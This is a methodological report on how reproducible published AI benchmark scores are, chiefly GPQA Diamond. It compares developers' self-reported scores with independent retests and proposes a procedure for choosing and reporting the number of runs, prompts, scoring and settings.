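Noise matters most when someone claims a small improvement. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested small open models whose developers had reported better mathematical reasoning. Many started from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model and were trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The researchers ran every model on the same software and hardware, tuned the settings for each one, and averaged ten runs on the smaller tests.

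The developers of the Open-RS series had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests. In the retest, its three models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 28.7% for the DeepSeek model they were based on. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in the series. Another model, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0% and did improve significantly across tests.

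Two other models, FastCuRL and II-Thought, made modest gains on the 2024 AIME that mostly did not carry over to the 2025 contest. Either the 2024 questions happened by chance to suit these models, or the developers had fitted their training to the older test. Running the 2024 questions again would not have revealed either problem.

The same model could also score differently on different machines. Across five computing clusters, AIME scores varied by up to 8% for one Open-RS model and up to 6% for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, even though the researchers averaged several runs.

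Scores would be less noisy on GPQA Diamond than on the AIME. The AIME has 30 questions, so one answer is worth 3.3 points, compared with half a point on Diamond. If models were equally unsure of each question on both tests, noise would be about 2.6 times smaller on Diamond, so a claimed gain of two points there needs the same kind of retest as a gain of five on the AIME.

### Epoch AI's check of eight models

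The most direct evidence on large developers comes from Epoch AI, which compared published GPQA Diamond scores with those from its own runs and found no sign of majority voting. For each developer, it used the best model it had tested.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
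| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that the company had endorsed. None of the eight differences was statistically significant.

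The seven companies that published scores could choose their own prompts, sampling and marking, and all had a reason to choose settings that raised their scores. Yet Epoch AI, using one standard set-up, came within three points of every score. xAI had used a vote over 64 answers for Grok 3 earlier in 2025, but its score for Grok 4 was only half a point above Epoch AI's. These small gaps seem reassuring, because some should have been much wider if developers were routinely inventing scores or hiding large votes.

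### How much inflation could the check have missed?

In Epoch AI's test, a difference would have counted as significant only if it reached about twice the standard error, or 4 to 6 points depending on the model. A developer that published the best of five runs would have gained one to three points, too few to count as significant.

The standard errors are also too wide for this purpose because they include chance variation in which questions were on the test. For GPT-5, a single run would have a total standard error of 2.6 points, while Epoch AI reports 2.2. Epoch AI usually runs this test 16 times. If it did so here, these figures imply that run-to-run noise was about 1.4 points for one run and 0.3 for the average of 16. The same calculation for Llama 4 Maverick gives 1.9 and 0.5.

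Epoch AI's test also leaves out noise in the developer's own score, which depends on how many runs the developer made. The comparison doesn't include that number. If Meta ran the test once, the 2.8-point gap for Llama 4 Maverick is about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference and could be chance. If Meta averaged 16 runs, the gap is about four times the standard error, which chance would almost never produce.

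Epoch AI probably ran Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only once each. Their standard errors match what a single run would give, and their scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers (145, 142 and 168). For these models, a gap of one or two points is weak evidence of a real difference on its own.

Taken together, though, six of the seven self-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and on average the seven are 1.1 points higher. If self-reported scores were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least six of seven would be too high only one time in 16. A test that also uses the size of the differences gives a chance of about one in 40 for an average this far from zero in either direction. Seven models are few for such a test, but the pattern is stronger evidence than any single row of the table.

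An excess of about a point could come from developers picking good runs or good settings. It could also come from Epoch AI's side, since a strict scorer and faulty hosting both lower scores. Results from Vals AI give the second explanation some support. Four of the models in its ranking are easy to match with Epoch AI's:

| Model | Published score | Vals AI's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
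| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 88.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 85.6% | 84.5% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.2% | 70.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 69.4% | 67.0% |

The developers' scores for these models are on average 1.2 points above Epoch AI's but only 0.2 above Vals AI's. Llama 4 Maverick, which has the largest gap in Epoch AI's comparison, is within half a point of Vals AI's score. Vals AI also tested Claude Opus 4.1 and an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those results are harder to match to published scores. Claude scored 76.3% with thinking and 70.0% without, so the published 74.9% is either slightly low or about five points too high, depending on which setting it describes. The experimental Gemini scored 80.8%, well below the published 86.4%, which may belong to a later version. These two results are compatible with some selective reporting, but the four clear matches don't suggest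 that developers systematically inflate their scores by a point.

The check is also limited because Epoch AI tested only one model per developer, so a company could have reported that model's score fairly and another's generously. In addition, the 74.9% for Claude Opus 4.1 is probably for the model answering without extended thinking, since its predecessor, Claude Opus 4, had a reported score of 79.6%. If so, this row doesn't check the headline score that Anthropic put forward.

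### Claude 3.5 Sonnet's missing ten points

Large gaps do happen, as they did with an older model. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024. Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs (standard error 3 points), or about 20 fewer correct answers. Other testers' scores were also well below Anthropic's. Vals AI got 59.3% for a model it lists as the latest Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Microsoft's researchers averaged 56.9% over five runs of a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

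Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings but couldn't identify which ones, because testers often don't report their prompt and temperature. Publishing only the best run can't explain a gap this wide. Even if all the chance error in a single run at 55% came from variation between runs, the best of 16 runs would score only about six points above the average.

The prompt could plausibly explain why Anthropic's score was higher than the outside testers' scores. In the Wharton experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored nearly 12 points higher when told to think step by step than when told to answer directly. But Epoch AI asked for step-by-step reasoning, so Anthropic must have done something more, or something must have lowered the outside testers' scores.

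In a post on Google's developer forum, *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a user compared the 82.8% and 86.4% that Google's release pages gave for two Gemini models with other results. The user's own scores, from OpenAI's simple-evals harness, were three to four points lower, and those on Artificial Analysis were lower by about as much. This is one person's test, reported without logs or the number of runs, so it deserves much less weight than Epoch AI's comparison. That comparison also lists 86.4% as Google's figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the gap there was 1.6 points.

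The user asked Google for its test details because an outsider who can't match the developer's settings can't tell why a repeat came out lower. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that organises published test results, collected 213 results for GPT-5 from 19 organisations, and 95% of those results lacked the temperature setting, the token limit or both. The missing token limits are the bigger problem, since users can't change the temperature on many of OpenAI's reasoning models. Three organisations' GPT-5 scores on MATH-500, a mathematics test, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

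### Repeats in 2026

Recent scores on GPQA Diamond replicate closely. The model index llmreference.com relays Epoch AI's own runs, which can be set beside published scores for three models:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% (in OpenAI's table) | 95.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 93.5% | 93.1% |

All three gaps are smaller than what one question adds to the score. For the first two models, the index lists Epoch AI's highest-scoring configuration, which suits a comparison with OpenAI's "maximum at any effort". Another setting could have produced a much larger gap. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 93.1% at maximum effort, 91.9% at high and 84.8% at low, so a test at low effort would have come out almost nine points below Moonshot's own score.

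Close agreement is also easier near the top of the scale, where voting, luck and clever prompts can raise a score only slightly. The 2026 results therefore show that developers' GPQA scores are accurate for these models, but they are a weak test of whether developers would inflate a score that had more room to rise.

Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also repeated the test on two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July. CAISI downloaded both models and ran them on its own servers with the settings their developers recommended. It measured GPQA Diamond scores of 90.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 91.4% for GLM-5.2, and reported that it had reproduced the developers' scores. CAISI concluded that both models trailed the American frontier, so it had no obvious reason to overstate their scores.

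According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reproduced the developer's score to rule out errors in its own set-up. A tester with that aim who gets a low score will naturally look for a fault, fix it and try again, but has no similar reason to investigate a score that matches. The procedure is a sensible way to make sure the model works properly, but as a test of the developer's claim it is biased towards agreement.

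Repeating a test with the developer's settings can confirm that the score is real, but it doesn't show that the score is comparable with a rival's, or that a customer who writes an ordinary prompt would get the same performance. For its mathematics tests, for example, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

The GLM-5.2 results also show how much a score can depend on the tester. Vals AI measured the model at 85.6%, almost six points or about 11 questions below CAISI. The two testers were much closer on other models, with CAISI 2.3 points higher for GPT-5.5 and 1.5 points lower for Claude Opus 4.8. Run-to-run noise would rarely produce a six-point gap at scores this high, so a difference in thinking effort, token limit or hosting is a more likely cause. CAISI, a government laboratory, was able to reproduce Z.ai's score, but if Vals AI had been the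 only outside tester, readers could have accused Z.ai of inflating it.

A developer can publish accurate scores and still make its model look better than it is. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) had committed to its own list of tests in advance, and on that list the model performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. GPQA was on both lists, and DeepSeek's score held up when CAISI repeated the test. The difference came from other tests, including two whose questions were not public.

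Scores may also replicate less well on newer science tests. The scores that OpenAI and Google DeepMind report for Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 differ by nine points, several times the largest gap in the 2026 GPQA results above. Epoch AI limits its conclusion to GPQA Diamond and warns that results may differ on other benchmarks.

### A repeat that could detect small inflation

Repeating the test on a single model can't show whether its developer published the best of several runs. Suppose a leading model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. A developer that ran the test once would often report a score one point above the model's true average, while the best of five runs would average 1.2 points above it. An outside tester would find about the same gap in both cases.

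Repeating the test on many models would help distinguish developers' reporting of single runs from picking the best of five. If a tester ran each of 20 models 16 times, the average gap between the developers' scores and the tester's would be about zero for honest single runs, with a standard error of 0.2 points. Picking the best of five every time would produce an average gap of 1.2 points, which is far too large to be chance. At GPT-5.6 Sol's price of about $20 per run, all these runs would cost around $6,400. The 20 models should include smaller and older ones as well as each company's best, because a score of 70% can be inflated more than a score of 95%.

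The tester would need to run every model twice, once with the developer's documented settings and once with a common set-up, which doubles the cost. A score that held up with the developer's settings but fell with the common set-up would be accurate but dependent on favourable settings. If it fell with both, that would suggest that the developer reported a selected run or used an undisclosed vote, or that the tester's access to the model was faulty. The tester should set the rules for finding and correcting faults before seeing any scores, and apply them to high results as well as low ones, to avoid the bias towards agreement.

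Developers could make repeat tests much more informative by publishing the number of runs and the marks for each question. If a 20-question gap like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came mainly from questions where one side's replies had no readable answer, the cause would be formatting or a token limit. If the gap were spread over questions that both sides had answered in full, the prompt or the sampling would be the more likely cause.

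## Which settings should be fixed and which reported?

It makes sense to fix the questions, scorer and rules for failed requests in advance, because using the same ones for every model puts no model at a disadvantage. Thinking effort, token limits, tools and prompts are harder to standardise, because a choice that suits one model may hold another back. These settings can reasonably vary between models as long as the evaluator reports them.

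### What four published set-ups leave open

Four public set-ups for GPQA Diamond come with enough detail for an outsider to rerun most of the test.

| Setting | Epoch AI | Inspect Evals | Hugging Face file | Liquid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | Usually 16 | 4 by default | 4 | 5 |
| Temperature | Developer's default | User's choice | Not in the file | 0.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Requested | Requested by default | Not in the file | Allowed |

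Epoch AI publishes its full logs and test code, but says only that the code is identical or extremely close to what it ran. It plans to record the exact version in future. Its main chart shows a range of one standard error on either side of each score. Such a range contains the true value only about two thirds of the time, so two models may be equally good even if their ranges don't overlap.

Inspect Evals defaults to four runs, but the December 2025 results on its own page come from one. The results include each model's accuracy, standard error and running time but not its effort level, which makes GPT-5.1's 65.2% hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro finished only 197 of the 198 questions. Its 92.9% could mean 184 right out of 198 or 183 out of 197, so a reader can't tell whether the testers counted the missing answer as wrong or excluded it. That choice hardly affects the score here, but it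 would if a dozen answers were missing.

Test software can read the Hugging Face task file directly, which avoids copying errors. The file sets the number of runs, turns on shuffling and specifies the scorer, but it has no line for the token limit or reasoning effort. Two testers could follow it exactly and still get scores as far apart as Kimi K3's at low and maximum effort.

Liquid AI documents the smaller choices most carefully. It calculates the order of the options from the text of each question, so everyone who uses its method gets the same order. It also records the version of the data and a content hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the questions. Its scorer deletes the model's reasoning before looking for the answer, so a model can't get credit for a letter that appears in the reasoning but isn't its final answer. The company tests every compressed model it publishes,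 because compression can change the score and customers often download those versions.

### What developers and researchers disclose

Scores in launch announcements are usually harder to reproduce. OpenAI's September 2026 table omits the effort level used for each score, but Anthropic's 2025 announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave most of the details needed to interpret its combined score. Google DeepMind used Artificial Analysis' results for Terminal-Bench-Science, which is a good way to avoid testing its own model more generously than rival models.

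Researchers who create benchmarks often leave out similar details. Ghaderi (*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, 2026) scored 12 well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described the test, software, settings, cost and failures. The four papers on older tests with fixed questions averaged 0.66, and the eight on agents averaged 0.38. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models. Ghaderi did all the scoring alone in one pass, so the averages are rough. They also don't measure whether a paper's results are correct.

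### Official guidance and whether it binds anyone

In January 2026, NIST released voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, mainly for technical staff who test AI systems. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), a trade press article, lists the main recommendations: evaluators should report confidence intervals or standard errors, avoid claims that go beyond what the test covers, and think carefully before giving a model internet access.

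The draft also advises evaluators to consider publishing results for each question, and treats releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton University researchers asked for firmer wording in their comments on the draft. It presents the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but they would make repeated runs a basic requirement, because a single run can't show whether a model always fails on the same tasks.

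NIST took comments until the end of March. In July, the International Network's guide still referred readers to the January draft. The latest draft from NIST's AI centre, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about uplift (how much AI helps people carry out tasks), not exam scores.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its guide for outside testers, and nobody has to follow it. It was the Network's first guide to best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It has four recommendations that would help anyone who later tries to repeat a test:

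- Write and approve the plan before getting access to the model.
- Record the model version, the company hosting it, the version of the test code and every setting.
- Keep full logs, including those of any second model that marks the answers.
- Check that model's marks against human marks on a representative sample.

The guide's advice on catching faulty hosting needs adjusting. The Network suggests comparing early results on the small set of exploration questions with the developer's published score, but elsewhere it suggests that this set might contain two to five questions. With five questions and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 18 points, so the check would miss even a large fault. The larger set of questions for tuning prompts would work better.

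The EU Code of Practice comes closest to a binding rule, but its elicitation requirements apply to risk tests, not to the score tables published when a model launches. According to the Future of Life Institute, elicitation can include more computation, tools, better prompts and further training. The code also requires risk tests to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, meaning that a result should reflect the model's ability rather than a fault in the test, and should hold outside the test.

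Companies don't have to sign the Code of Practice. They can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Act itself is law, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall.

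METR's elicitation guidelines are also voluntary. Their advice to fix simple failures or count them as successes is reasonable when the aim is to avoid underestimating a dangerous ability. But following it in a launch table would credit the developer with answers that its customers never receive.

### A common format for results

Even careful testers record their settings in different ways, which makes results hard to combine. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) introduces a shared format and a public collection of results in that format. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes its four parts:

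- who produced the result and how
- which model they tested, and whether they ran it themselves or through a hosted service
- the settings they used to generate the answers
- what the scores mean

Testers can add the model's reply to each question. They can also send a result to Hugging Face, which shows the score on the model's page with a link to the full record, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. Both developers and outside testers can contribute.

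A common format makes missing settings easy to spot, but it doesn't fill them in. Leaderboard maintainers could also reject results that leave out the effort level, token limit or number of runs.

### A procedure for GPQA Diamond

The evidence on how each setting affects scores suggests the following procedure, which the evaluator should write down before testing the model:

1. Use all 198 questions and record the version of the data. Keep every question in the count, even if its answer key later looks wrong.
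2. Put the right answer at A, B, C and D equally often. In 16 runs, each question's answer can appear in each position four times, so a model that favours A gains nothing.
3. Mark every reply with both a lenient pattern and a second model that has the answer key. Where they disagree, a person who doesn't know which model wrote the reply decides. A reply that ends with two letters is wrong.
4. Resend a request that fails for technical reasons up to three times, without looking at any marks. Count missing, unfinished and refused answers as wrong, and report how many there were of each.
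5. Choose the prompt using questions outside Diamond, and report how many prompts you tried.
6. Calculate the number of runs from the error you can accept.
7. Test rival models in the same way and at about the same time.
8. Report single-attempt accuracy first. Give any score from stronger elicitation separately, with the method and the cost per question.
9. Publish the mark for each question on each run.

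Evaluators disagree about whether a refusal counts as a failure, so the procedure uses one rule and includes the numbers readers need to apply another.

The larger GPQA sets in the Hugging Face file are a convenient source of questions for choosing prompts, once the evaluator removes the 198 Diamond questions. Their answer keys are less reliable, but a wrong key lowers every prompt's score by about the same amount, so it matters less for choosing a prompt than for reporting a score.

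Zhu and colleagues recommend rerunning rival models under identical conditions instead of copying their published scores. Otherwise, the differences that statistical tests measure may come from the set-ups as much as from the models. Chandrahas had this problem with Meta's table of nine models, which doesn't show whether Meta ran its competitors' models itself or copied their developers' scores, and no calculation can correct for differences in set-up afterwards.

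The file of scores for each question can be simple. Chandrahas's software needs a table with the question's ID, the model, the score and a number identifying each repeat. Sixteen runs of GPQA Diamond produce 3,168 rows per model. With that file, anyone could compare two models question by question or check whether one developer's lead comes entirely from chemistry.

### Choosing the number of runs

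Zhu and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs, N:

N ≥ (z × s / e)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the score between runs, e is the error the evaluator can accept, and z depends on the confidence level the evaluator wants (1.645 for 90%). Since nobody knows s in advance, they suggest estimating it from a first batch of runs, calculating N, doing any extra runs, and recalculating.

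They started with 64 runs and found that they had needed no more than 28 on this test. A smaller first batch would have saved money, as their own scores for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model show. An evaluator who wanted an error of at most one point could have started with the first eight runs:

| Runs so far | Average score | Standard deviation between runs | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
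| 8 | 40.0% | 3.86 | 41 |
| 41 | 40.1% | 3.03 | 25 |

After eight runs, the formula gives a required total of 41, so the evaluator does 33 more. The new estimate of s is lower and the formula now gives only 25, so the evaluator stops. The first answer was too high because eight runs are too few to estimate s well. In other cases the first answer could be too low, and the evaluator would need to do more runs after the second calculation.

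It is also possible to set the number before seeing any scores, by assuming the largest possible value of s. For a model with 95% accuracy that is 1.55 points, which would happen if the model had the same 95% chance on every question. Measuring the gap between two such models to within one point takes twice as many runs of each model as measuring one score that precisely:

2 × (1.645 × 1.55)² = 13 runs

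Rounding up to 16 runs gives every answer position the same number of runs. At GPT-5.6 Sol's price of ten cents per question, 16 runs cost about $320 per model. Weaker models need more runs because their scores can vary more. For two models scoring 80%, limiting the error to one point could require 44 runs each, and with 16 runs the error could be up to 1.7 points.

This error covers only the noise between runs, not the choice of questions.

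### A sample report

Larch and Alder are two invented models from rival companies. A report on them could open with this sentence: "Larch answered 91.0% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly on a single attempt at its default effort, and Alder answered 89.0% correctly under the same conditions." The details would follow in a table:

| Result | Larch | Alder |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, default effort | 91.0% | 89.0% |
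| Error from run-to-run noise (90% confidence) | ±0.6 | ±0.6 |
| Output tokens per answer | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Cost per question | $0.08 | $0.05 |
| Refused answers | 22 of 3,168 | 6 of 3,168 |
| Unfinished or missing answers | 15 of 3,168 | 5 of 3,168 |
| One answer, maximum effort | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Majority vote over 16 answers, maximum effort | 93.9% | 93.4% |
| Cost per question with the vote | $3.84 | $2.56 |

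The report would then list the settings that applied to both models:

- Test: all 198 questions, 16 runs at each effort level, with the right answer in each position four times
- Access: each developer's own service, dated model versions, 1 to 3 December
- Generation: no tools, no system prompt, the developer's default temperature, up to 64,000 tokens per reply
- Prompt: one prompt for both models, the best of four on 200 GPQA questions outside Diamond
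- Marking: a pattern and a second model on every reply, with a person deciding 41 disagreements

Larch's lead at default effort is 2.0 points, with an error of 0.8 points from run-to-run noise, so it did better on these questions. To claim that Larch is better at questions of this kind, the evaluator also has to allow for the choice of questions. If the difference between the two models' accuracy on a single question has a standard deviation of 18 points, the standard error of the lead is 18/√198, or 1.3 points, and the 90% error is 2.1 points. The lead is slightly smaller than that, so the evaluator shouldn't make the broader claim.

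Counting refusals against Larch made little difference to its score. Even if it had answered all 22 refused questions correctly, it would have scored 91.7%.

The vote reuses the 16 answers from the runs at maximum effort, so it adds nothing to the cost of the test, but a customer would pay 48 times as much per question for it as for one answer at default effort. It has to count votes by option rather than by letter, because the letters change between runs. Under the vote, Larch leads Alder by one question, with 186 right to Alder's 185. If the announcement gave only Larch's 93.9% with the vote and Alder's 89.0% without it, a reader would think that Larch was five points ahead.

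The whole evaluation would cost about $1,700 at $20 per million output tokens.

### Objections to a common procedure

Some developers object that a shared prompt can handicap a model trained on a different format. On GPQA Diamond, the handicap is probably less than three points for a model that reasons at length. The evaluator can check by asking each developer for a prompt and trying all of them on the tuning questions. If a model does clearly better with its own developer's prompt, the evaluator can report a second score for it.

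The AI Security Institute found that elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so it standardised how its teams run elicitation experiments to let others reproduce and compare the results. Evaluators could similarly make the same number of attempts to find a good prompt for each model, even if the models end up with different prompts.

The objection is stronger for tests in which a model works through a long task on a computer. Changing the software around the model has shifted scores on a software repair test by up to 15%. On such tests, the evaluator should run each model twice, once in a program shared by all the models and once in its developer's own, and report the two scores separately.

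Publishing full replies may also put the questions and worked answers into the training data of future models. Epoch AI puts its GPQA logs behind a CAPTCHA to block bots. For FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark whose questions are mostly private, it shows the replies to only ten public questions. A table of marks avoids this problem because it contains only question numbers and scores. For a private test, the evaluator could publish the marks and let an outside auditor read the replies.

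Cost is a small obstacle on GPQA Diamond but a serious one on larger tests. Artificial Analysis spent $3,013 on one pass of GPT-6 Astra through its nine-test index, so 16 passes would cost about $48,000. The International Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, and which steps a tester with little money should prioritize. Such a tester could reasonably do four runs and publish the wider error. With four runs each, the error in the gap between two models scoring 95% on GPQA Diamond would be at most 1.8 points. A tight budget is no reason to leave out the settings, since reporting them costs almost nothing.

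Developers also keep some settings secret, such as how many lines of reasoning a product follows before it replies. If that number is undisclosed, the report should list it as unknown rather than assume it was one. The report should also give the model's exact name, including any date, because a company can update a model without renaming it. Inspect Evals' results list GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a date in the model name, but Gemini 3 Pro only as a "preview", so someone who repeats the test later can't be sure of getting the same version.

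Any fixed procedure will also go out of date. A standard written for the models of 2023 might have required temperature 0, which many reasoning models do not accept. The procedure needs version numbers, and evaluators should report the version with every score. Inspect Evals already keeps a dated list of changes to its GPQA test. When a new version changes how models produce answers or how the scorer marks them, evaluators should rerun a few older models to show how much of any rise in scores came from the new procedure.
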